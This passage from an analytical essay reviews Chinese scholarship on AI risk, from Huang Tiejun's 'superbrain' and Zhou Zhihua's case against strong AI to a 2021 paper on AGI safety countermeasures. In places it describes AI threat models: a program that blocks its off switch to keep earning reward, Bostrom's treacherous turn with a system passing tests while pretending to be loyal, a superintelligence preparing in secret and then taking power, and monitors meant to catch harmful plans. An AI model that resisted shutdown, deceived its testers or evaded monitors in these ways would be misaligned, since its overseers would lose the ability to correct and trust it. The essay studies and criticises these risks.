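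A government may indeed start a war more readily if machines replace some of its soldiers, but this applies to any government with such machines. It was a mistake to mention only Western countries, since the largest war to begin in the next few years was Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023), most of them at Tsinghua University, were more even-handed in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"). They compared proposals to learn from earlier arms control agreements, to ban lethal autonomous weapons and to regulate how the technology develops, and concluded that none would prevail soon.

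Economists as well as security scholars worried about technological independence. Yu and Li noted that no company from mainland China was among the world's ten largest chip sellers in 2016. Zhang and Xu claimed that some developed countries put back doors in their AI products, but gave no evidence about any particular product.

The doctrine is broad enough to include all these subjects, but it offers little help in deciding which danger is most likely or what to do first. Li Yan (2024) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations wrote in *人工智能与国家安全* ("AI and national security") that the field still lacked practical frameworks.

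### Huang and Yao on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it changed the examples social scientists used more than the argument they made. In 2023, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong published one of the early Chinese articles on what ChatGPT meant for national security. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington translated the article as *A Reshaped World?*.

Huang and Yao distinguish technical power, institutional power (over international rules and standards) and "discursive power" (influence over what people say and believe). In their view, whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms and preferences has discursive power. They describe how OpenAI's staff supplied sample conversations and the company used ranked answers to train the model further. If the people who rank answers consistently prefer one account of a political dispute, the chatbot will tend to repeat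 it to millions of users, many of whom will take it as neutral.

The article explains well how a chatbot could spread a political view, but the explanation applies equally to Chinese chatbots, whose developers must follow the state's content rules. The direct danger to China was also smaller than the article implies, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

Huang and Yao also misunderstand how the chatbot learns. They write that it corrects and records mistakes that users point out. A correction in one conversation does not change the model for anyone else unless the company uses it in later training. This strengthens their case, because it leaves the company with even more of the power.

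According to Arcesati and Creemers, the article covers many other risks, including that chatbots could expose government secrets and personal data, make crime easier, be put to new military uses and cause mass unemployment. Huang and Yao also feared that Western countries would use chatbots to manipulate Chinese public opinion, and that the world would divide into AI "haves and have-nots". They proposed that China share training data and technology with other countries through new regional organisations. Xi had presented AI as a chance for China to overtake its rivals, but Huang and Yao thought this would be difficult.

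### Was it mainly about protecting the regime?

Creemers concludes from Huang and Yao's article and three other texts that China's first priority is to manage risk, particularly threats to "regime integrity" such as undesirable content. Zhang and Xu's work fits this reading very well, since they want the government to win control of public opinion against hostile media and to use AI to strengthen the political system. The doctrine also supports Creemers's reading, because political security is its foundation.

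It is less convincing for social science as a whole. Creemers and Arcesati commented on only four texts, two of which report what officials said. Yu and Li worry about social conflict, but most of their study concerns wages, schools and insurance. Tian and Guo discuss accidents that could happen in any country.

Chinese and Western writers also shared many security concerns. Arcesati points out that Western debates contain similar fears about China's use of AI to manipulate opinion. In 2019 Yang described national security as the main American concern about AI, citing a bill in Congress for a commission on the subject, while the European Union and Britain looked more at privacy, jobs and ethics. Wang's 2020 review drew on a 2018 report by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and several Western partners on malicious uses of AI. The Chinese security articles differ mostly in counting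 loss of faith in the ruling ideology as a harm in itself.

Zhang and Xu also say little about surveillance by the Chinese state. They discuss the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed and warn that companies collect sensitive data to predict people's behaviour, but they do not ask whether Chinese police or officials might misuse the same technology. An omission in one article does not prove that the subject was forbidden, and CESI had warned in 2018 that government departments could misuse citizens' data.

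Scholars could sometimes object to a particular project. In October 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, publicly opposed a plan to sort passengers on the Beijing subway by facial recognition. In 2024 she criticised a government proposal for a national internet ID, and her post soon disappeared from the social media platform Weibo. The second case clearly shows that such criticism had limits, but it came after this period, and censors may act faster on social media than the editors of a specialist journal do.

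## Did Chinese scholars take strong AI and human extinction seriously before ChatGPT?

Some Chinese scholars took strong AI and human extinction seriously from 2015 onwards, and others publicly told them not to. Unlike writers on jobs or ideology, these scholars had no past harm to point to, so they argued about what people could build and how it would behave.

Chinese scholars drew much of their material from foreign warnings. In April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking (2017) told a technology conference in Beijing by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. Two years earlier, a Chinese essay, *人工智能的五大派* ("The five schools of AI"), had noted the constant warnings that machines would rule humans and complained that people often talked past each other because they meant different things by "AI". It added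 that if computers can do everything a brain does, the next questions are how to make them do it and whether anyone should.

### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, thought that a machine could match the human brain and then surpass it. Going by the summary in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, his newspaper article of January 2015 argued roughly as follows:

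1. Engineers can approximate the brain, either in physical devices or in a simulation, and nothing fundamental prevents this.
2. A close enough approximation would be as intelligent as a person.
3. Machines also have advantages over brains. They have better components, can run without rest, can cooperate in any number and can repeatedly improve themselves.
4. Machines can therefore become more intelligent than people.

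The argument that a brain can be copied is fairly strong, at least for anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system, but it doesn't show when that might happen. Huang based the timing on exponential trends in technology, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. But engineers could have faster chips and still not know how to copy a brain. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons, and three decades later nobody could reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it.

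Huang was more hopeful than afraid. He thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could transcend its physical limits and merge into a grander stage of evolution. Readers who want humans to continue as they are might call that extinction. Huang admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

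### The reply that it was too remote

The sharpest early reply came five months later in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") whether the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake people, was science or junk science. He criticized a popular American blog post based on the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which had spread on WeChat in Chinese translation.

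William Wang concluded that Kurzweil's singularity theory was junk science. He argued that it had no precise mathematical statement, measurable test or repeatable experiment, and that it had produced no useful technique in the ten years since Kurzweil's book. He also pointed out that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity pills to his followers. In 2015, he wrote, speech recognition often failed with children, old people and strong accents, and no program could explain what "buy" means in "Xiao Ming bought a car". He told readers that they had no need to worry, and ended with a colleague's joke that the robots' batteries would run out in 20 minutes.

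He was right that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was not a scientific result. But Kurzweil's pills have no bearing on whether engineers can copy a brain, and a list of what programs could not do in 2015 is weak evidence of what they would do later. By 2023, according to Logogram, Huang observed that language models had more general knowledge than any individual person.

A better argument that strong AI was far off came from brain research. In a public debate printed in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* in July 2017, the computer scientist Wei Hui said that people badly underestimate how complex human intelligence is, and find out only when they try to simulate it. Pu Muming (2019), in *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain research"), wrote that neuroscientists understood well how single nerve cells handle information but knew little about the whole network, and had only a crude understanding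 of thought, decisions and consciousness. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain soon, but a weaker reason to doubt strong AI if engineers can reach similar abilities another way.

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also took part in the newspaper debate, had already suggested in 2015 that strong AI might be worrying even if it was far off. He thought the step from weak to strong AI could take decades, but that forecasts for the next step, to superintelligence, ranged from only two years to 30. He expected humans to start losing control at the strong stage and to have lost it completely by the time AI became superintelligent. If he is right, people who wait for strong AI before preparing may have very little time. Jiang said everyone agreed that the last step would be fast, but William Wang, for one, rejected the whole forecast.

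### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving it alone

Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, agreed that strong AI was remote but did not think it harmless. In January 2018 he published a two-page article, *关于强人工智能* ("On strong AI"), in the same magazine. By strong AI he meant an artefact that equals or exceeds human intelligence, has a mind and consciousness, and acts on its own intentions. His argument had four steps:

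1. Mainstream AI research has always aimed at better tools, and progress with tools will not by itself lead to strong AI.
2. Researchers who wanted to build strong AI would not know how to go about it.
3. If they succeeded anyway, people would face a conscious being more capable than themselves, with no reason to accept human rule.
4. Researchers should therefore not attempt strong AI, even if it is possible.

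So Zhou could be calm about the research of his day and still think the fears of people like Hawking had some basis. His claim about the mainstream was already doubtful in 2018, since DeepMind and OpenAI had both been founded with general AI as their goal. Neither was trying to make a machine conscious, though, so Zhou could have replied that they were not working on strong AI in his sense. Including consciousness in the definition makes his claim easier to defend but less useful, because a machine might have the dangerous abilities without being conscious.

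Huang answered in the February issue with *也谈强人工智能* ("Also on strong AI"). His main objection was that a route to strong AI did exist, and he had set one out in a 2017 paper, *Imitating the Brain with Neurocomputer*. He argued that understanding how intelligence works is among the hardest problems people face, so it is unwise to make that understanding a precondition for building general AI. Engineers have often built a thing first and explained it later, as with the first aeroplane. He concluded that they should imitate the brain's neurons and connections in electronic devices, give the machine senses and a body, and train it.

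This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody knows the way, but it makes Zhou's warning more serious. Someone who has copied a brain without understanding it cannot easily check what the copy wants or predict what it will do. Inventors can test an aeroplane they do not fully understand and risk one crash, but if a test of a machine that can outwit its makers fails, they might not be able to run another. Huang later co-wrote the 2021 paper on strong AI, which took up this danger by listing models that nobody can interpret among the sources of risk.

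The questions the two men disputed remained under discussion after the magazine issue. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), a survey of opinion in China, has both in its title.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be conscious?

Many scholars dismissed the danger because machines were not conscious. In Beijing in July 2017, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones. The sociologist Yu Hai answered him in Wenhui Bao (2017). Yu agreed that all existing machines had intelligence without consciousness, but argued that Harari's prediction assumed the inorganic beings would be conscious and failed completely without that assumption. He wrote that a machine could learn what people like but would never understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Yu left open whether engineers could one day give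 a machine a "heart" capable of such understanding, and he trusted that people would not let their own creation end them.

Liu Feng, who studied the internet as a kind of brain, made a similar point in a discussion published by the science forum SELF (2018). He said European scientists had connected many simulated neurons and no consciousness had appeared. He argued that because basic questions about consciousness remained unsolved, there was no scientific path to it, and some of the fears were groundless.

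Both men may have been right about consciousness but wrong about the danger. A virus can kill millions of people without having a mind, and a program does not need one to work against its operators. Suppose a program earns one point for every hour it runs, and its operators plan to stop it after two hours, though it would run for ten if left alone. A program that blocks the off switch gains eight points. Unless its designers penalise blocking the switch heavily enough, training will favour that behaviour, even if the program does not fear death or know that it exists.

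A 2020 warning by the network security specialist Fang Binxing can be read this way. Fang wrote about "AI actants", AI systems that can act in the world. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates him as saying that such systems might evolve until they need to defend their "right to survive". He warns that if they then did not hesitate to harm people to protect themselves, they would become autonomous systems able to fight humans, which would be a disaster for humanity.

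Fang's statement is conditional and gives no probability. The first condition is the difficult part, because natural selection made people and animals want to survive, and a machine has no such history. Programs like the one in the example above could still have a reason to keep themselves running, because that makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised this argument in 2014. The phrase "right to survive" is unfortunate because it makes a side effect of pursuing other goals sound like a moral claim.

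Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher who wrote of "near worries" and "far worries", did treat self-awareness as central. He thought the machines of 2018 had no will of their own because they could not rewrite the rules they ran on. His far worry was a superintelligence that could rewrite its own rules. Weng summarises Zhao as saying that human existence would then become completely technological and people would lose their leading place in the world. This worry is broader than extinction, because people could survive in comfort but no longer decide anything important. It also resembles his near worry more than the names suggest, because people who already depend on machines for everything they need, and have grown apart from one another, would be badly placed to resist a superintelligence.

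A Marxist reply avoided the question of consciousness. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or to serve humanity?"), argued that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which depends fundamentally on a society's mode of production. This explains well why a factory owner and a worker may see the same robot differently. It does not help much with a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, because the owners would lose control of it too. Yuan could answer that competition for profit makes companies hurry and test too little, but a state-owned laboratory racing a foreign rival has the same reason to hurry.

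### Wang Yanyu's list of present risks

Wang Yanyu avoided the dispute over machine consciousness by defining "strong AI 2" as AI that only has to set its own goals, whether or not it is conscious. His 2020 article is also unusual in treating extreme risk and everyday accidents as parts of one subject.

Wang divided present risks into eight kinds. The first two in the table come from the technology itself, the next five from people, and the last from combining AI with another science.

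| Kind of risk | One of Wang's examples |
|---|---|
| AI failure | Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist abuse in 2016 |
| Loss of control | A researcher programmed a robot in 2015 to refuse orders that endangered it |
| Digital security | Malicious bots made up 28.9 percent of internet traffic, according to a 2016 report |
| Shaping of ideology | The terrorist group ISIS used bots and apps to spread its messages |
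| Social risk | Fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice in 2019 and tricked staff into transferring money |
| Military and national security | A drone carrying explosives flew towards Venezuela's president in August 2018 |
| Misuse and poor management | New York police arrested 2,878 people with the help of facial recognition, many of them innocent by Wang's account |
| Combination with other sciences | Researchers used AI to find nearly 6,000 unknown viruses |

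Unlike many of his colleagues, who wrote in general terms, Wang collected real cases, but he was not strict about which to include. His drone and malicious bot cases don't necessarily involve AI, since a person can fly a drone by remote control and a bot can be a simple script. The robot that refused orders did what its programmer intended, so it was not out of control even by Wang's own definition. He also describes a film in which tiny drones kill a classroom of students and says the technology already exists, but doesn't mention that campaigners against such weapons staged the scene.

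### Seven routes to a machine with its own goals

Wang's more original contribution is a list of ways in which strong AI 2 might come about:

1. Machines that decide partly on their own become fully independent. A South Korean company's gun turret could in principle already work without human intervention.
2. Machines learn from one another. In 2019 the Toyota Research Institute presented a system in which one robot shares its experience with all the others.
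3. Devices learn directly from their users, without sending anything back to a central computer where developers could check it.
4. A system repeatedly improves its own code. Wang cites AutoML, a Google system of 2017 that designs other AI systems.
5. A system's behaviour "mutates" when it applies old knowledge to new situations or is changed from outside. In 2016 a Russian robot called Promobot twice left its laboratory without permission.
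6. A "seed AI" forms its own goals without anyone supplying them. Wang's nearest example is a 2019 robot from Columbia University that built a model of itself and used it to pick up objects and write.
7. Engineers add biological parts such as implanted memories, or grow artificial brains. In 2019 laboratory-grown brain tissue produced weak electrical waves.

These examples all show machines with new abilities, but none clearly shows a machine with a new goal. The turret fires at targets its makers chose. Google's engineers set AutoML's tasks and specified the type of design it could search among, so Wang was wrong to say that it worked completely outside human control. The Columbia robot learned how its own arm moved, but people told it what to pick up. Promobot rolled out of an open door, which may only have been a publicity stunt and does not necessarily show that the robot decided to escape.

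The list is more useful as a set of things to watch. Learning on users' devices, for instance, would make it harder for developers to notice changes in behaviour, whatever their cause. Several routes could also combine. If one delivery robot learned that it finished more deliveries by ignoring the stop button and shared the lesson with 10,000 others, the problem would be much bigger than one faulty robot.

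Wang considered the arrival of strong AI 2 highly probable, given enough time, because researchers keep trying to make systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves. A constant 1 percent chance each year would mean a chance of about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95 percent over three centuries. But if the yearly chance keeps shrinking, for instance because governments learn to regulate the research, the total may stay low forever, so Wang's conclusion depends on his belief that governance will fail.

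### Why governance might fail

Wang gave four reasons for this belief.

Wang's first point was that ethical codes do not bind anyone. More than 70 existed by 2020, and most had neither clear limits nor penalties. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on these weapons, and the meeting produced only non-binding recommendations. The weapons declaration is Wang's best example. His other example, that Google built the Go program AlphaGo despite having an ethics board, is weak because a program that plays Go endangers nobody.

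Wang also thought companies could not resist money. The Dutch peace organisation PAX assessed 50 technology companies on their part in developing autonomous weapons and rated 21 "high concern". Google had promised to leave Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but Wang doubted it would stay away from such work. He claimed that Google had deleted its motto "Don't be evil", but the company had only moved the phrase to the end of its code of conduct. Google also left Maven because its employees protested, which partly weakens his claim that companies cannot resist money. Wang accepts this elsewhere in the article, where he lists pressure from unions and staff as one way to manage risk.

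Terrorism was another reason, since AI software is easy to spread and hard to track, as CESI had warned in 2018. Small attacks could also cause widespread panic, for example if a swarm of robots appeared in a railway station.

The last reason was scientists' belief that research should have no forbidden zones. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used image recognition system, gave up computer vision because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Kevin Zakka, a robotics researcher formerly at Google, responded that scientists should continue their research and use their influence to warn people. Wang thought most would side with Zakka. If so, Zhou's appeal to leave strong AI alone could not succeed, because a few researchers could defeat it by ignoring it. Yu Hai's trust that people would not let AI end them has the same problem, since people who want to avoid a disaster may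 still fail to stop the few who are causing it.

Wang backed this up with the work of his colleague Liu Yidong, who had written since 1999 about "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识), meaning knowledge that can cause enormous destruction. Liu described four dilemmas. Competition drives people into great mistakes (the prisoner's dilemma). These mistakes are hard to correct once under way, as a high-speed train is hard to stop. Technology's benefits do not cancel its harms (the double-edged sword). Great mistakes become easier to make until ordinary people and even robots can make them, which Liu compared to a magic ring that gives anyone power. He also argued that AI could threaten humanity well before it surpassed people in every respect, for example by producing ruin-causing knowledge itself. Liu may have had in mind something like the virus example in Wang's table.

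### A science of machine risk

Wang's remedy was a new field, "machine risk studies" (机器风险学), separate from ethics. Its researchers would start from the harm a technology could do, record accidents, forecast future dangers and publish regular "roadmaps" of risk, with special attention to strong AI 2. They would draw red lines around some kinds of research, and governments would enforce them with fines, withdrawal of funding and prosecution. Natural scientists, who know how the systems work, would have to work with social scientists, who know how societies react.

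Wang cited an alternative from Chen Xiaoping, a robotics expert at the University of Science and Technology of China, who wanted scientists to identify specific dangerous techniques in advance and ban their use. The two proposals are compatible, and both face the problem Wang had just described. The governments that would have to enforce the red lines include those that refused to negotiate about autonomous weapons. Wang partly recognised this and did not insist on universal agreement. He thought two or a few companies could begin with rules they would actually follow. That might prevent some accidents, but a red line around strong AI 2 would achieve little if laboratories outside the agreement could cross it.

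### What they took from Bostrom, Tegmark and Asimov

Much of the reasoning about extinction came from abroad. Wang took from Bostrom both the idea of existential risk and a scenario in which a superintelligence improves itself, prepares in secret and then openly takes power. He also cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people might be unable to intervene effectively once a machine had started. The idea of the singularity came from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

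Wang also repeated an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if one AI can build a slightly better one, which can build a better one still, the process will lead to superintelligence after enough generations. The argument needs a further premise. Chalmers stated one, that improvements stay proportional, and discussed reasons to doubt it, but Wang's summary leaves it out. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as good as the original. But if the first improvement is 10 percent of the original ability and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 percent.

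The physicist Max Tegmark's influence came partly through the Asilomar Principles, since he helped found the institute that organised the conference. Wang praised the principles on human control and self-improving systems. The engineers' 2021 paper also cited Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Asimov's laws forbid robots to harm people, but many of his stories are about how such rules go wrong. The laws would not make Wang's strong AI 2 safe, because a machine that can replace its goals could also replace the laws.

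The Chinese authors added most when they wrote about institutions. Bostrom's scenario focuses on what a superintelligence would do, while Wang and Liu explain why companies, armies and scientists might build one even after hearing the warnings. Huang proposed a technical route through brain-like hardware. Neither contribution makes an intelligence explosion more likely in itself, but Wang and Liu's answers the objection that people would see the danger and stop.

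### Zeng Yi and the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, helped to bring long-term AI risk into the Beijing AI Principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. One of the 15 principles, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence and calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

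The clause names superintelligence as a proper subject of research, which CAICT's six categories had not done a year earlier. It does not say that superintelligence could destroy humanity, and it neither limits building it nor commits the Beijing academy to any particular amount of safety work. Logogram finds that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research since.

In his research, Zeng takes the opposite view of self-awareness from Zhou and Zhao. His group worked on a robot that recognises itself in a mirror (2017), a model of how one mind represents another (2020) and a robot model of pain (2022). *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later set of slides by Zeng, presents these as steps towards a moral machine. A machine that can perceive itself might learn to tell itself from others, then to feel with them, and then to help them without orders. In the same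 slides, Zeng warns that an AI able to evolve might change its goals, exploit human limitations, or deceive and destroy people before they notice.

Zeng's plan depends on the hope that self-perception leads to sympathy. The two often go together in people, but a con artist also understands other minds well and uses that knowledge to cheat them. So far the experiments give little support to either Zeng's hope or Zhao's fear. A program can pass a mirror test without any inner life, by matching the movements it sees with the commands it has just sent to its motors.

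After ChatGPT appeared, Zeng argued that people should change too. Wasil and Durgin quote him asking in 2023 why, if people are not kind to other forms of life, a superintelligence that sees people the way people see ants should be kind to them. This is a good moral challenge, but as a forecast it assumes that a superintelligence would copy human conduct or judge people by it. One with an unrelated goal might do neither, in which case being kind to other forms of life would not protect people.

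### Zhang Bo and the control already lost

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, described losing control of machines as an immediate worry, not a long-term one. In a 2022 speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen, which Logogram quotes, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary."

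Zhang meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and that their designers cannot fully determine what they will do. His examples of harm were biased algorithms and forged video. People could still switch these systems off, so control was lost only in a weak sense. But his remark undermines the assumption, shared by William Wang and many others, that control problems would arise only once machines were intelligent. If designers cannot guarantee the behaviour of a simple image classifier, they have little reason to think they can do so for a system that can plan.

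He saw a conflict between intelligence and control that better engineering might not remove. He thought a machine that always obeys cannot be very intelligent, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. This is too simple if taken literally, since a good surgeon uses a great deal of initiative and still stops when the patient withdraws consent. But training a machine to combine initiative and restraint in this way is much harder than describing the combination.

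Zhang hoped that a "third generation" of AI would help by combining the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with learning from data. He had a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. He recommended laws and public scrutiny to counter deliberate misuse, and thorough testing and supervision, from research to use, to guard against accidents. In 2022 he still dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

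## What did the 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence argue, and does the argument hold?

Three years after his exchange with Zhou Zhihua, Huang Tiejun returned to strong AI in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, written with first author Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and four others. The paper came from Peking University's computer science department and went online on 1 June 2021 in the Academy of Engineering's special issue on AI *anquan*. Liu and colleagues write in the conclusion that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result will inevitably be disaster. They never use the word "extinction", but few Chinese engineers had published anything as stark.

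Sheehan considers the argument "not especially novel" and thinks the paper matters because of Gao. Besides lecturing the Politburo, Gao directed a major AI laboratory and sat on several high-level bodies that advise the government on science and technology. Huang has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Officials already sought advice from Gao and Huang on how to develop AI, so their warning was harder to dismiss as speculation than a philosopher's would have been.

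Gao's signature does not show how worried he is, though. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility. The paper is also poor evidence that other engineers were concerned, because its authors complain that Chinese universities and companies focus on developing AI and pay little attention to AGI safety.

### A machine modelled on the brain

Liu and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a single, conscious system for every kind of intelligent behaviour. They say that improving the algorithms of weak AI is not enough to reach it. They expect researchers to analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail within about 20 years, and engineers to build "brain-like machines" from the results. This was Huang's route, and it had official support. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs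 in AI by modelling human cognition.

The general-purpose chatbots of the following years came from larger and larger artificial neural networks. This counts against the paper's view of how artificial general intelligence would be reached, but it barely weakens the paper's warning, most of which would apply to any very capable system.

The paper also cites the dispute between Zhou and Huang, and reports that Zhang Bo and the mathematician Xu Zongben thought AGI was far off. It does not openly take sides, but it describes AGI as a machine that people want and are already creating, which in effect supports Huang's position.

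### Three sources of risk

Liu and colleagues trace the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识).

The paper's main example of an uninterpretable model is a brain-like machine that diagnoses patients. Doctors could count how often it was right but could not tell which facts about a patient had led to a diagnosis. Even if it was right 95 times in 100, they could not tell whether its next diagnosis would be wrong. The paper also warns that noise in the machine's electrical pulses might change its answers, and that image generators learn to leave out whatever is too hard to draw. Someone who knew about such a gap could exploit it.

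None of the paper's examples of unreliability involves AGI. A European rocket failed because a number was too long for the hardware. A false assumption in trading software caused the "flash crash" on Wall Street, which, according to the paper, cost more than a trillion dollars, though most of that loss lasted only minutes. Another example is hackers stealing personal data. The authors infer that AGI would suffer similar attacks once it was in wide use. This claim is modest and convincing, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

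The passage on consciousness starts with engineers who build an initial agent and the rules by which it evolves. People can control the initial agent, but an AGI could design new rules itself, perhaps far more efficiently, and improve itself repeatedly until it was beyond human understanding. According to the paper, an AGI's computing ability has no theoretical limit, a conscious AGI could share what it learns and gradually take over human activities, and lawyers would disagree about whether it was a person or property.

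Neither self-improvement nor resisting an off switch requires consciousness. The harms that the paper attributes to consciousness, mainly lost work and legal confusion, are much milder than the disaster in its conclusion. The claim about unlimited computing ability is wrong as stated, because every machine needs chips, electricity and time.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

Logogram finds that the three sources roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind set out this division in September 2018, according to Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, a text from a machine learning conference, describes specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding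 and controlling what it does. CSET uses the same three groups.

In the Western scheme, uninterpretable models fit well under assurance, and the rocket and the trading software are failures of robustness. The two schemes divide problems slightly differently, since noise that changes a diagnosis would also be a robustness problem in the Western one, while the Chinese authors discuss it under interpretability.

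"Autonomous consciousness" is a poor match for specification, which CSET describes as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want. A program can fail at this without being conscious or improving itself, as the boat-racing program did when it circled for points. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) built small test environments that separate specification problems from robustness problems. The program being tested receives a reward, while the researchers score it with a second measure hidden from it. The problem is one of robustness if the reward and the hidden measure agree, and one of specification if they differ, because the program may then do exactly what the reward encourages and still behave badly.

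A simple program with a badly chosen goal does not clearly fit any of the 2021 paper's three sources of risk, and the paper addresses that problem only when it discusses remedies. However, its third source covers machines that redesign themselves, which the Western division does not list separately.

### Ability, motivation and behaviour

Liu and colleagues propose assessing an AGI's risk by its ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape, where height shows how hard a task is for computers and a rising sea shows what computers can do. The critical point comes when the sea covers AI design, because computers then take over from people the work of improving AI.

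The part on motivation is mostly about human choices, such as how to avoid an arms race or keep AI from increasing inequality. It then discusses what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The paper argues that a weak AI is no cause for worry, but that once an AI is conscious and surpasses people in every respect, it is hard to tell whether it will keep obeying. Bostrom's version is more worrying, since a clever machine may behave well because it is weak and wait until it is stronger.

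This possibility matters for the third part, on behaviour. The paper compares people and an AGI to an employer and an agent who may have plans of their own, and concludes that good behaviour in early tests cannot show that the system will be reliable later. A simple example, not from the paper, shows why. An inspector thinks a system is equally likely to be loyal or only pretending to be. If a loyal system and a skilled pretender would both pass every test, the odds are still even after 1,000 passes. The tests are still worth running because they would catch a clumsy pretender. CAICT later suggested misleading a model about whether it is in training, which is one way to make pretending harder.

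The 2021 paper calls these three parts an assessment system, but none of them has a scale, a threshold or a worked example, so an inspector could not use them to decide which of two AI systems was more dangerous.

### Countermeasures in research and in use

For the research stage, Liu and colleagues want a better theory of how neural networks work, strict control of an AGI's basic values, and more standardisation. In their design, a "value network" guides an "action network" that carries out the steps. They think the value network would be too complex to restrict directly, so engineers would add explicit rules to the action network to block wrong acts one by one. A separate monitor would follow the sequence of acts and interrupt the machine if it departed from the right values.

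The monitor is the most practical idea in the paper, and it makes up for a weakness in the rules. A rule might forbid a machine to cut a hospital's electricity but let it update software, change passwords and restart equipment. The machine could then cut the electricity through a series of permitted steps, which only something that watches the whole series would notice. Logogram compares such ideas to current research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if nobody trusts them. The monitor's task is difficult because it has to recognise a harmful plan from a machine that may plan better than the monitor's designers.

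The proposals on standards are less relevant, because standard building blocks and training methods would mainly make networks faster to train and easier to move between machines. The last proposal is for standards to keep the design, training and operation of AGI secure, but it lists no requirements for them.

The application stage begins with harm that people cause, through forged video, careless design or malicious components from other suppliers. The authors mention airliner accidents in which the autopilot was wrong and the crew could not switch to manual control. They then turn to the motives of a superintelligent machine and summarise four options from Bostrom:

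- Direct specification gives the machine rules or a goal. Asimov's first law leaves both "harm" and "human" undefined, and a machine with the goal of keeping people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity gives it modest ambitions, so that it keeps its own behaviour within a set range.
- Augmentation starts with an agent that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent, though the motives may not survive the change.
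- Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

The paper points out faults in direct specification and augmentation but says almost nothing about how to achieve the other two. Its headings also put the choice of motives in the application stage, which is confusing because a superintelligent machine might resist having its motives changed. The text is better, since it says that people must make the choice in advance.

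The paper also recommends training more Chinese specialists and cooperating with other countries, and cites a declaration on AI that 25 European countries had signed. It calls for countries to share the results of AGI research. Sharing them would spread knowledge of how to build AGI as well as how to control it, and the paper does not distinguish between the two.

### The argument as premises

Liu and colleagues never set out their argument for catastrophe in one place. Put together from different parts of the paper, it runs roughly as follows:

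1. An AGI can design the rules of its own development, and may do so much better than people can.
2. Each improvement makes further improvement more efficient, so the AGI comes to far exceed human understanding.
3. People then cannot tell whether it will obey them, and its earlier behaviour is no guide.
4. Unless people have given it suitable motives in advance, it will act against their vital interests.
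5. People will be unable to stop it.
6. An intelligence explosion will therefore be catastrophic by default.

The first three steps are in the paper. The fourth and fifth are not stated as claims, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

### Does self-improvement have to explode?

The first two steps have the same gap as Wang Yanyu's version of Chalmers's argument, because they give no reason to think that later improvements will stay large. A formula shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself adds an amount g to its ability, measured as a percentage of what it could do at the start. Each improvement then makes possible another one that is k times as large. The total gain is

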